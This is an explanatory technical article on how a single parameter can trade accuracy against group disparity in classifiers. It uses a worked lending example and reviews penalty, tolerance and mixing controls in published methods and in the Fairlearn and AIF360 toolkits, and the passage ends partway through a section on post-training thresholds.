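# Single-parameter control of the fairness-accuracy trade-off in classifiers: design options and limits

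## Classifiers, group disparities and the idea of a single control

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories using information about each one. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and some American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will return for it. When the cases are people, classifiers often give favourable decisions to one group, such as men or one ethnic group, at a higher rate than to another. Narrowing that difference usually makes the classifier less accurate.

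Some classifiers have a control parameter, a single number that a user can set to trade accuracy against the disparity between groups. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, argue that the right balance depends on the stakes and on local law, so a model with one fixed balance will suit some users badly. Rules also change over time. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, imagine a company that launches a model under current guidelines, faces stricter ones a few months later, and finds retraining too expensive.

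### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers for yes-or-no decisions work in two steps. The first estimates the probability that a person has the positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. This estimate is the score, S. The second step compares S with a threshold, t, and the decision, D, is positive (D = 1) if S > t and negative (D = 0) otherwise.

A threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest errors if the scores are right. Approving someone whose chance of repaying is p is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing them is a mistake with probability p, so approval is less likely to be a mistake exactly when p exceeds 0.5. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives this result and warns that in credit work the "positive" class is often default, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false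 negative. Here the positive outcome is repayment and the positive decision is a loan.

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 each in group 1 and group 0. Their repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 0. Each range is 0.8 wide, so every slice of width 0.1 within a group's range holds 125 people. The lender's scores equal the true probabilities. No real lender can count on this, but it means that none of the results below are due to a bad model.

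The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the positive outcome. With an even spread, the base rate is the midpoint of the range, which is (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6 in group 1 and (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4 in group 0. The lender can expect 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 0 to repay if they get a loan.

With the threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the share of group 1 approved is (1.0 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.625, or 625 people. In group 0 it is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.375, or 375 people. The rule approves 250 more people in group 1 than in group 0, even though the scores are accurate and the rule does not use group membership.

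The average score on each side of the threshold gives the expected number of correct decisions. In group 1, the 625 approved applicants have scores from 0.5 to 1.0, averaging 0.75, so 468.75 of them repay. The 375 refused applicants average 0.35, so 243.75 would have defaulted. That makes 712.5 correct decisions out of 1,000. In group 0, the 375 approved applicants average 0.65, so 243.75 repay. The 625 refused applicants average 0.25, so 468.75 would have defaulted, and the total is again 712.5. Accuracy is therefore 71.25% in each group and overall.

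### Measures of accuracy and disparity

A stands for the group, Y for the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and D for the decision. The vertical bar means "among those with".

Accuracy is P(D = Y), the share of all decisions that match the outcome.

The demographic parity gap is P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0), the share of group 1 that receives the positive decision minus the share of group 0 that does. Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero. The sign shows which group receives the positive decision at a higher rate, but a control usually acts only on the gap's absolute value.

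The true positive rate of group a, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share who get a loan among the people in that group who would repay. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same in both groups.

The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of would-be defaulters in group a who get a loan. Equalized odds requires true positive rates and false positive rates to each be equal across groups.

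Precision is P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a): of the people who get a loan, the share who repay it.

At the common threshold of 0.5 the lender's figures are these.

| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Share approved | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| True positive rate | 468.75 / 600 = 0.781 | 243.75 / 400 = 0.609 | 0.172 |
| False positive rate | 156.25 / 400 = 0.391 | 131.25 / 600 = 0.219 | 0.172 |
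| Precision | 468.75 / 625 = 0.750 | 243.75 / 375 = 0.650 | 0.100 |
| Accuracy | 0.7125 | 0.7125 | 0 |

So the disparity is 0.25, or 0.17, or 0.10, or nothing at all, depending on which row one reads.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed replacing demographic parity with equalized odds or equal opportunity, for two reasons. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity while choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. If the invented lender could foresee every repayment, it would approve 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 0. The 0.20 gap in approval rates would violate demographic parity, even though every creditworthy applicant in both groups would get a loan.

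One reply is that a lender must partly guess the true positive rate, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, add that the recorded outcomes can also be skewed. Repayment records typically cover only formal banks, and immigrant communities have historically borrowed more informally, so the records understate how reliably their members repay. Measuring demographic parity requires only the decisions, which the lender always has. This is a practical advantage, but it does not answer the first objection of Hardt and colleagues. The invented lender monitors the demographic parity gap.

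### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Low disparity alone is easy to achieve. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant. It approves about 500 people in each group, and the true and false positive rates are 0.5 in both groups, so the coin satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. But the lender's decisions are right only half the time. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2020) uses random decisions as its extreme case of a classifier that is perfectly fair "by almost all measures" but that nobody would want. Precision is an exception, since the coin's precision equals the base rate, which is 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other. Hardt and colleagues point out that refusing everybody is another trivial way to reach equalized odds.

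The coin is a bad choice because the lender can have the same gap with far fewer mistakes. Suppose it approves applicants scoring above 0.6 in group 1 and above 0.4 in group 0. Each group then has 500 approvals, so the gap is zero. In group 1, approved applicants average 0.8 and refused applicants 0.4, giving 400 + 300 = 700 correct decisions. In group 0, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, giving 300 + 400 = 700. Accuracy is 70%, compared with 50% for the coin.

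One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and disparity and strictly better on one of them. The fairness-accuracy frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of classifiers that no other classifier dominates. From any point on the frontier, reducing disparity means accepting lower accuracy, and raising accuracy means accepting more disparity. The lender's frontier runs from the common threshold (gap 0.25, accuracy 71.25%) to the threshold pair 0.6 and 0.4 (gap 0, accuracy 70%), and the coin is far from it. Moving from the common threshold to the pair adds 25 errors in 2,000 decisions.

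A good control parameter moves a classifier along the fairness-accuracy frontier, whereas with a poor one the user gives up accuracy for a smaller gain in fairness than was achievable. A developer normally cannot tell which is happening from the trained models alone, because the frontier is a property of the population and the trained models may all fall short of it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frontier itself from scores and group labels, as a benchmark for any method.

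### Three meanings of 0.1

Suppose the lender buys a classifier with a dial set to 0.1. The effect of this setting on applicants depends on which of three kinds of control the developer built.

The first possibility is a penalty weight, written λ. The developer picks the classifier that minimises

error rate + λ × |demographic parity gap|,

so λ says how much one unit of disparity costs relative to one unit of error. Wei and Niethammer observe that many methods which act during training minimise a sum of this form. A working example is the "prejudice remover" in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, where the penalty parameter has the name eta and a default value of 1.0.

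At λ = 0.1, the common threshold gives a total of 0.2875 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.3125. The thresholds 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.30 + 0 = 0.30, the lowest total available. This seemingly mild weight closes the gap completely because removing the disparity adds little error in this population. If group 1 were instead spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 and group 0 from 0 to 0.6, the same weight would lead to the same two thresholds, but they would approve two thirds of group 1 and one third of group 0, leaving a gap of 0.33.

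The second possibility is a tolerance, δ, which is the largest disparity allowed. The developer minimises the error rate subject to |gap| ≤ δ. At δ = 0.1, the lender's best choice is to approve above 0.56 in group 1 and above 0.44 in group 0. That gives 550 and 450 approvals, a gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 70.8%. At δ = 0.3, the constraint would have no effect, because the common threshold already produces a smaller gap.

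Penalty weights and tolerances are closely related. Sharma and colleagues distinguish the "δ-fair" classifier from the "λ-fair" one and show that every classifier on the frontier is the λ-fair classifier for some λ. But the matching λ depends on the population, so they have to search for it by repeatedly halving an interval. For the lender, a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.06, but finding that weight requires the distribution of scores.

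A mixing position, written α, places the model between two endpoints that the developer prepares, one accurate and one fair. In the method of Han and colleagues, the endpoints are two complete sets of neural-network weights, ω₁ and ω₂, and the model in use has the weights (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂. The lender can imitate this with thresholds. Its accurate endpoint is 0.5 for everyone, and its fair endpoint is 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other, so α = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.51 and 0.49. This narrows the gap only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.225.

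| Control set to 0.1 | Thresholds (group 1, group 0) | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | 0.60, 0.40 | 500, 500 | 0 | 70.00% |
| Tolerance δ | 0.56, 0.44 | 550, 450 | 0.100 | 70.80% |
| Mixing position α | 0.51, 0.49 | 612.5, 387.5 | 0.225 | 71.24% |

The meaning of a mixing position also depends on how strict the fair endpoint is. If the developer had stopped at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44, setting α to 1 would still leave a gap of 0.10. Han and colleagues control this strictness with a separate penalty strength, A, which they fix at 1 in their main experiments and warn readers not to confuse with α.

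Even the direction of the scale is a convention that varies between papers. A setting of 0.1 is almost no intervention on Han and colleagues' scale but a strong one on the scale used in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020). That paper studies the prediction of numerical quantities, and its α is the share of the original unfairness that may remain, so 0 is the fair end and 1 is unconstrained. The optimal predictor gives weight √α to the unconstrained predictor and 1 − √α to the fair one, or about 0.32 and 0.68 when α = 0.1. The square root arises because the paper measures unfairness as a squared distance between the groups' distributions of predictions. For the lender's scores with a threshold of 0.5, setting α = 0.1 would cut that squared distance to a tenth but leave a demographic parity gap of about 0.08, nearly a third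 of the original gap.

Of these controls, only a tolerance lets the user specify a disparity directly. With a penalty weight or a mixing position, the user has to set a value, measure the resulting disparity and adjust. Chzhen and Schreuder's α is in between, because it sets the disparity as a proportion of the original, so a user who knows the original disparity can calculate the new one.

Even when the control is a tolerance, its effect depends on how it is defined. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, has a parameter called difference_bound, which is 0.01 if the user sets no bound. It limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be larger than the bound. For example, if two groups of equal size have an overall approval rate of 50%, a bound of 0.1 permits rates of 60% and 40%, which is a demographic parity gap of 0.2. One of the library's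 training algorithms also has a tolerance called eps. According to the Fairlearn documentation, the constraint violation can reach twice the sum of eps and a term for how far the optimisation is from its best solution.

### Choices that come before the control

Before a dial can work, someone must decide which quantities it trades off. The most visible of these decisions is the choice of disparity measure. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 bring the lender's demographic parity gap to zero, but they also reverse the gap in true positive rates. Group 0 now has the higher rate, with 300 of 400 good borrowers getting a loan (0.75), compared with 400 of 600 in group 1 (0.67). A user who cared about equal opportunity would say the dial had gone too far. When base rates differ, no useful classifier meets both demographic parity and equalized odds, so no compromise setting satisfies everyone.

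The developer must also decide whether to compare rates by subtraction or by division. At the common threshold, the lender's approval rates differ by 0.25 and have a ratio of 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. In the United States, discussions of disparate impact often refer to an "80 percent rule", which uses the ratio, and 0.6 is well below 0.8. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) recommend the ratio in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* unless the application gives a reason to use the difference.

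The choice of accuracy measure can matter more than the dial setting. Plain accuracy counts a bad loan and a missed good customer as equal mistakes, but in lending a bad loan is far more costly. The credit-scoring case study in *Classification* assumes, for illustration, that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Under that assumption, a loan breaks even when the probability of repayment, p, satisfies p = 6 × (1 − p), so the most profitable threshold is 6/7, or about 0.857. About 179 applicants in group 1 clear it, but none in group 0 do, because the highest score there is 0.8. The difference in approval rates falls from 0.25 to 0.18, which a lender watching only the difference would record as an improvement, even though the ratio of the rates falls from 0.6 to zero.

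Plain accuracy and the six-to-one version also both assume that a given kind of error does the same harm to everyone it affects. Mitchell and colleagues question this assumption. Being refused a loan for a degree is probably worse than being refused one of the same size for a holiday home.

The law partly determines which groups to compare. In the United States, for instance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The law does not determine how finely to divide people or whether to consider combinations of these characteristics. Mitchell and colleagues cite Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women, whose treatment by their employers did not count as discrimination against women in general. A control that equalises approval rates between men and women, and separately between ethnic groups, can miss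 a disparity of that kind. Such a control also covers only people who apply. If a lender's marketing never reaches some neighbourhoods, or its staff discourage certain people from applying, approval rates can be equal even if the exclusion is complete.

Finally, the developer needs to know whether the model may use group membership when making decisions. Leaving it out does not remove the disparity. The lender's common threshold ignores group membership and still produces a gap of 0.25. In larger datasets, other features often reveal the group anyway. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where each site visited is only a weak clue to a person's sex, but many sites together predict it fairly well.

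Using group membership, however, has consequences that applicants can see. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, two people who both score 0.5 get different answers solely because they belong to different groups. This is the usual objection to separate thresholds, which may also be illegal in some settings. Han and colleagues avoid the problem when decisions are made, since their network does not take group membership as an input, but they still need it in the training data. A lender that is not allowed to record membership cannot train such a model and has no direct way to measure the gap that its dial is meant to control.

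## Controls set before training

In the oldest designs, the control parameter is part of the training problem. The developer picks its value before training and has to retrain the model to change it.

### A penalty added to the loss

Training normally searches for the model with the smallest loss, a measure of how badly the model fits past cases. A penalty design adds λ × disparity to this loss.

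*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima et al., 2012) adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression, a standard method that converts a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability. The paper uses η for the weight of this penalty and λ for an ordinary term that keeps the model's weights small. This notation can mislead anyone comparing papers.

Their disparity term is the mutual information between prediction and group, which measures how much a person's group reveals about the prediction. For each person in the training data, the penalty adds up this quantity over both possible outcomes y:

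P(y | person) × ln( P(y | group) / P(y) ).

The first factor is the model's predicted probability for that person. P(y | group) is the average of those probabilities in the person's group, and P(y) is the average over everyone. In the loan example, the average score is 0.6 in group 1, 0.4 in group 0 and 0.5 overall, so the penalty is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or about 0.020 per applicant. Because the penalty depends on average scores and the demographic parity gap depends on approvals, the penalty is a surrogate for the gap, a smooth quantity that training can optimise in its place.

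The penalty also weakens as the groups get closer. If the average scores moved to 0.55 and 0.45, the gap would be half its original size, but the penalty would fall to a quarter of its original value, 0.005. Closing the rest of the gap would then reduce the penalty only slightly. With the plain λ × |gap| used in the earlier loan calculations, each unit of gap adds the same penalty all the way to zero, which is why a weight of 0.1 could close the lender's gap completely.

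Nobody can tell in advance what disparity a given η will produce. Kamishima and colleagues tried several values of η on 16,281 census records, predicting whether each person had a high income. The gap below is the share of men predicted to have a high income minus the same share for women.

| Penalty weight η | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.851 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 |
| 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 |
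| 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 |

At η = 30, in the last row, the model is barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everybody. That would be right about 76% of the time, since about a third of the records were for women, and about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes. At η = 15, the model is both less accurate and less fair than an older method by Calders and Verwer, which reached an accuracy of 0.813 with almost no gap on the same data.

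Each change to η requires retraining the model, and the developer may have to try several values to reach the desired disparity. The version in AIF360 works only with logistic regression, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods. Researchers continue to propose new penalty terms, such as the one in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025).

### A limit on disparity

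Directly minimising the error rate subject to a tolerance, |gap| ≤ δ, is hard. A tiny change in a model's weights usually changes no decisions, and a slightly larger one flips a decision. The gap therefore moves in jumps, so there is no slope for the training procedure to follow.

Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues got around this in 2017 by limiting a covariance. For demographic parity, their constraint has the form

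|average of (A − Ā) × d| ≤ c,

where A is a person's group (1 or 0), Ā is the average of A, and d is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the approval side. For a linear model, this quantity changes smoothly and in proportion to the model's weights, so standard solvers can handle it. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *OmniFair*, point out that the method works only for classifiers with an explicit decision boundary, such as logistic regression.

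The bound c limits the covariance, which is different from the gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender uses S − 0.5 as the distance, and its average is 0.1 in group 1 and −0.1 in group 0. With two groups of equal size, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between these averages, or 0.05. A user who set c to 0.05, hoping for a gap of at most 0.05, would get the unconstrained classifier and a gap of 0.25. A covariance of zero makes the average distances equal but does not guarantee equal approval rates.

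Some tolerances limit a ratio. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) describes the meta fair classification algorithm, whose bound σ is the lowest acceptable ratio between the groups' values of the chosen measure. A larger σ is stricter, and σ = 1 requires perfect equality. With σ = 0.8 applied to approval rates, the lender's best classifier would approve about 56% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, a gap of 0.11.

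### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to enforce a tolerance on the decisions themselves with almost any learning algorithm. The method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others.

The method's tolerance ε caps each group's distance from the overall approval rate, so the lender sets ε = 0.05 to allow a gap of 0.10. Training is treated as a game between a learner, which minimizes its loss, and a second player, which sets penalties on the groups whose rates break the limit. In the lender's case, the penalties reduce to one number, λ. Approving someone in group 1 adds 2λ to the learner's loss, approving someone in group 0 subtracts 2λ, and an ordinary mistake adds 1.

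Suppose for now that group membership is one of the features the model can use. The game then goes as follows.

1. The penalties start in balance, so λ = 0. The learner trains an ordinary classifier, which approves everyone above 0.5. The approval rates are 62.5% and 37.5%, each 12.5 points from the overall rate of 50%.
2. The limit is 5 points, so the second player raises λ. At λ = 0.03, the learner's best response is to approve above 0.53 in group 1 and above 0.47 in group 0. The rates are now 8.75 points from the overall rate, which is still too far, and λ rises again.
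3. If λ reaches 0.08, the thresholds are 0.58 and 0.42, and the rates are only 2.5 points from the overall rate. The classifier is now stricter than the user asked for, so λ falls.
4. The program keeps an average of all the classifiers so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount, ν, by changing its choice.

For the lender, λ settles at 0.06, which gives thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44, the same as those found earlier for a tolerance of 0.1. The user specifies only the tolerance, and solving the game produces the matching penalty weight, which the user does not see.

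Approving a group 1 applicant whose chance of repaying is p has an expected cost of (1 − p) + 2λ, and refusing has an expected cost of p. Approval therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above a threshold of 0.5 + λ. In group 0 the sign of λ is reversed, so the threshold is 0.5 − λ. With groups of other sizes, the extra cost of approving someone in group a is λₐ / pₐ minus the sum of all the groups' penalties, where λₐ is the group's penalty and pₐ is its share of the data.

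The output is a set of classifiers with a probability for each. The program decides each case with a classifier drawn at random according to these probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues allow this because mixtures can achieve better trade-offs than any single classifier in the set. According to the Fairlearn documentation, running the same data through the model twice may give different answers. A lender could fix the random seed, but it would still have to explain to a refused applicant that another draw might have approved the loan.

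A developer who wants a single deterministic classifier can use a grid search, which Agarwal and colleagues also describe. The developer trains one model for each of several penalty values and keeps the one with the preferred balance of fairness and accuracy. With two groups, the search has one dimension, because the adjustment for one group determines the adjustment for the other. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to be practical.

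Every round of the game requires a training run, and changing the tolerance means starting a new game. For demographic parity, the number of rounds is proven to be at most 16B² × ln(2k + 1) / ν², where k is the number of groups and B is a cap on the total penalty. For two groups, with B = 10 and ν = 0.01, that is about 26 million rounds. Far fewer are run in practice, and Fairlearn's version stops after 50 by default. Fifty training runs take little compute for a small logistic regression but a lot for a large model. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists this repeated retraining among the method's limitations, along with slow convergence that is sensitive to its settings.

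### Turning one number into example weights

OmniFair, Zhang and colleagues' system, uses the same connection between penalties and costs. The user sets a tolerance, and the system searches for a single λ that meets it. For each λ it tries, it changes only the weight of each training example, which determines how much a mistake on that example counts. Most learning algorithms already accept such weights, so they need no modification.

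The idea depends on treating an approval as a correct prediction if the person repaid and an incorrect one if they defaulted. A model will therefore approve more people in a group if correct predictions carry more weight for the group's repayers and less for its defaulters. OmniFair maximises accuracy plus λ times the difference in approval rates, calculated as the less-approved group's rate minus the more-approved group's. Written out person by person, this sum gives each example a weight of 1 plus or minus λN/n, where N is the total number of examples and n is the number in that person's group.

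The lender has N = 2,000 and n = 1,000, so the weights are 1 ± 2λ. The weights at λ = 0.06 are as follows, with the numbers of repayments and defaults calculated from the base rates.

| Training examples | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 600 | 0.88 | 528 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 400 | 1.12 | 448 |
| Group 0, repaid | 400 | 1.12 | 448 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 600 | 0.88 | 528 |

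In the weighted data, repayers make up 54% of group 1 and 46% of group 0, compared with 60% and 40% before. An accurate model trained on these data approves a group 1 applicant when 0.88 × p exceeds 1.12 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.56. In group 0 the threshold is 0.44. The reductions approach gives the same result when λ = 0.06, where its learner uses the same four weights.

A small group's weights can become negative even when λ is small. If group 0 had only 200 of the 2,000 applicants, its weights would be 1 ± 10λ, or 1.6 and 0.4 at λ = 0.06. Above λ = 0.1 the smaller weight would be negative, and many learning algorithms do not accept negative weights. The reductions approach avoids this problem by flipping the example's label and making its weight positive, which has the same effect on the count of mistakes.

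To find λ, OmniFair first trains a model with λ = 0 and stops if its disparity is within the tolerance. Otherwise it tries λ = 1, doubles λ until the disparity is small enough, and then repeatedly halves the search interval until it is narrower than 0.0001. Halving works because the disparity on the training data moves in only one direction as λ increases. During the search, Zhang and colleagues measure disparity on separate validation data. If λ = 1 is large enough, the search takes 16 training runs. They report that the system ran up to 270 times faster than methods that build fairness into the training procedure.

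The same tolerance reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. With a tolerance of 0.03 on the difference in positive decisions, OmniFair's logistic regression lost 2.1% of accuracy on census income data and 1.2% on records of criminal defendants, but only 0.1% on data from a bank's marketing campaign.

With more than two groups, the tolerance can still be one number, but the system needs a separate penalty weight, λ, for each pair of groups it compares. In one example, Zhang and colleagues compared African American defendants with white defendants and with Hispanic defendants, allowing a difference of 0.03 in each comparison. The search ended with λ values of 0.18 and 0.06, which a user could not have reached by setting a single λ for both comparisons.

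OmniFair can also handle precision, which the reductions approach cannot. But the weights then depend on which people the model approves, which in turn depends on the weights. OmniFair therefore raises λ in very small steps and uses the previous model's decisions to set the next weights. This gives an approximate answer and takes many more training runs.

### Repairing the data or the scores

A developer can also change the features instead of the learning algorithm or its weights. Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). Their method repairs one feature at a time. It finds each person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values. For example, two people at the 70th percentile of income in their respective groups would have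 the same repaired income.

In a partial repair, a repair level r between 0 and 1 moves each person only some of the way:

repaired value = (1 − r) × original value + r × common value.

The repair level, r, sets how far the features move from their original values toward fully repaired ones. PikaLab's *Disparate Impact Remover*, the documentation of a student-built version, explains that a level of 0 leaves the data unchanged. The repair level does not determine how much the decisions will change, since the model is trained afterwards. Even at r = 1, a model may be able to infer the group from a combination of features, because the repair treats each feature separately.

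Meike Zehlike, Philipp Hacker and Emil Wiedemann apply a similar idea to scores. Their parameter θ sets how far each group's score distribution is moved towards the barycentre, the common distribution that requires the least total movement from all the groups. At θ = 0 the scores stay as they are, and at θ = 1 all groups have the same distribution. They interpret θ as a view about where the differences between groups come from, with values near 0 suiting someone who trusts the scores and values near 1 suiting someone who thinks the groups are really alike and the measurements biased.

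For the lender, the common distribution is an even spread from 0.1 to 0.9. Full repair subtracts 0.1 from every score in group 1 and adds 0.1 to every score in group 0. At θ = 0.5 the shift is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 on the moved scores is equivalent to original-score thresholds of 0.55 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 0. The gap is 0.125, half the original. It halves exactly because the scores are evenly spread, and other distributions would give a different proportion.

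Changing a repair level on the features requires preparing the data and training the model again. Changing θ requires retraining only if the moved scores feed into another model. A lender that applies θ to finished scores can change it at any time.

### Parameters in Fairlearn and AIF360

The two toolkits offer all three kinds of control, often under names that do not reveal which kind they are.

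| Library and method | Parameter and default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, constraints for the reductions approach | difference_bound, 0.01 if no bound is set | Tolerance on each group's distance from the overall rate |
| Fairlearn, constraints for the reductions approach | ratio_bound, none | Tolerance on a ratio |
| Fairlearn, ExponentiatedGradient | eps, 0.01 | Cap on the total penalty |
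| Fairlearn, GridSearch | constraint_weight, 0.5 | Penalty weight for choosing among trained models |
| Fairlearn, CorrelationRemover | alpha, 1 | Mixing position between original and filtered features |
| Fairlearn, AdversarialFairnessClassifier | alpha, 1.0 | Penalty weight |
| AIF360, PrejudiceRemover | eta, 1.0 | Penalty weight |
| AIF360, ExponentiatedGradientReduction | eps, 0.01 | Cap on the total penalty, as in Fairlearn |
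| AIF360, GridSearchReduction | constraint_weight | Penalty weight, as in Fairlearn |

Since Fairlearn 0.5.0, the parameter eps has only capped the total penalty, which affects how far the result can exceed the fairness tolerance. The tolerance itself is set by difference_bound, a parameter of the constraint. eps is easy to misread because its description in the Fairlearn documentation still begins with "Allowed fairness constraint violation". The AIF360 implementation accepts either a full Fairlearn constraint or just the name of one, so a user who gives only the name and then adjusts eps never changes the tolerance.

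Fairlearn uses the name alpha for two different parameters. In CorrelationRemover, alpha has a maximum of 1, which removes all the linear correlation between the group and the other features. AdversarialFairnessClassifier trains two neural networks together, one to make the predictions and one to infer the group from them. Its alpha sets how much weight the first network's training gives to preventing that inference, and a user can raise it well above 1.

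GridSearch can miss the useful settings. By default, Fairlearn tries about ten penalty values between −2 and 2, roughly 0.4 apart. The lender's whole frontier lies between penalty weights of 0 and 0.1, so the default grid could produce the unconstrained classifier and one that favours group 0, but nothing in between. Adjusting constraint_weight would not help, since it only chooses among the models that the grid has produced. A developer should narrow the range first and check that the resulting models cover the disparities of interest.

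The defaults given here for ExponentiatedGradient and GridSearch are from Fairlearn 0.9 and may differ in other versions. The newest release in piwheels' package listing, *fairlearn*, is 0.14.0, from June 2026.

### When to build the setting into training

These controls suit a developer who trains the model, expects to keep the same setting for a long time, and can test a new model whenever the setting changes. They are the natural choice when the law or company policy permits using group membership in training but forbids using it in decisions. The covariance bound, the reductions approach and OmniFair's weights can all meet this restriction. Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover cannot, because it learns separate model weights for each group. The repair methods cannot either, because they use a new applicant's group to find the applicant's rank within it.

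Hiding group membership from the finished model can lower its accuracy considerably, as the lender's case shows. Suppose the model uses only the score. Between 0.2 and 0.8, every score is equally common in both groups, so changing a decision there affects both groups alike and leaves the gap at 0.25. Only group 1 has scores above 0.8, and only group 0 has scores below 0.2. Reducing the gap to 0.10 with the least loss of accuracy means refusing the 75 people in group 1 scoring between 0.80 and 0.86 and approving the 75 people in group 0 scoring between 0.14 and 0.20. Accuracy falls to 66.3%, compared with 70.8% when the model may use group membership.

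The resulting rule is also hard to defend. It rejects an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying and approves one with a 15% chance, because in this population an applicant's group can be inferred from those scores. The lender could prevent this by using a single threshold for everyone. But any common threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a gap of exactly 0.25, so the control would have no effect in that range.

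Real models have many features, and some may reveal the group but do little to predict repayment, which would make the loss of accuracy smaller. The main experiments of Agarwal and colleagues do not show how much smaller, because every model could use group membership when making decisions. The researchers included it as a feature to make the comparison with other methods fair.

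## Controls that can be changed after training

A lender with one accurate model can move along the fairness-accuracy frontier by changing only the thresholds that turn scores into decisions. Each change takes a fraction of a second because the model doesn't need retraining. Some neural networks can also be adjusted after training because they are trained for a range of settings at once.

### The best thresholds for a given penalty

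Suppose the lender wants to minimise

error rate + λ × gap,

where the gap is the demographic parity gap with its sign, so a negative gap lowers the total. There are N applicants, and π₁ and π₀ are the shares of them in group 1 and group 0.

The comparison of costs used for the reductions approach also works here, for groups of any size. Approving someone in group 1 whose chance of repaying is p adds (1 − p)/N to the expected error rate and 1/(π₁N) to the gap, because group 1 has π₁N members. Refusing them adds only p/N to the error rate. After multiplying everything by N, approval has the lower cost when

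(1 − p) + λ/π₁ < p, or p > 1/2 + λ/(2π₁).

In group 0 an approval reduces the gap by 1/(π₀N), so the threshold moves the other way:

p > 1/2 − λ/(2π₀).

The total is a sum of separate contributions from each person, so choosing the option that adds less for each person minimises it. If the scores are the true probabilities, no other rule can do better.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved a more general result, in which the threshold can vary from person to person. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived the group thresholds from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for choosing between two hypotheses. Applied to fairness, the lemma means first changing the decisions that narrow the gap most per unit of accuracy lost. Their derivation also links the size of the threshold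 shift to a tolerance, δ, so the user can specify the disparity directly. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the same shift for yes-or-no decisions.

The best rule moves the smaller group's threshold further, because changing that group's approval rate by one percentage point affects fewer people. Suppose group 1 had 1,800 of the lender's 2,000 applicants and group 0 had 200, with scores spread as before. The gap closes at λ = 0.036, where the thresholds are 0.52 for group 1 and 0.32 for group 0, and the lender approves 60% of each group. This changes 90 decisions, 45 in each group, and accuracy falls from 71.25% to 70.8%. Moving both thresholds by 0.1 would also close the gap, but accuracy would fall to 70%.

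### The lender's gap and accuracy curves

With 1,000 applicants in each group, both shares are 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. The approval rates are (0.5 − λ)/0.8 in group 1 and (0.3 + λ)/0.8 in group 0, so

gap = 0.25 − 2.5λ.

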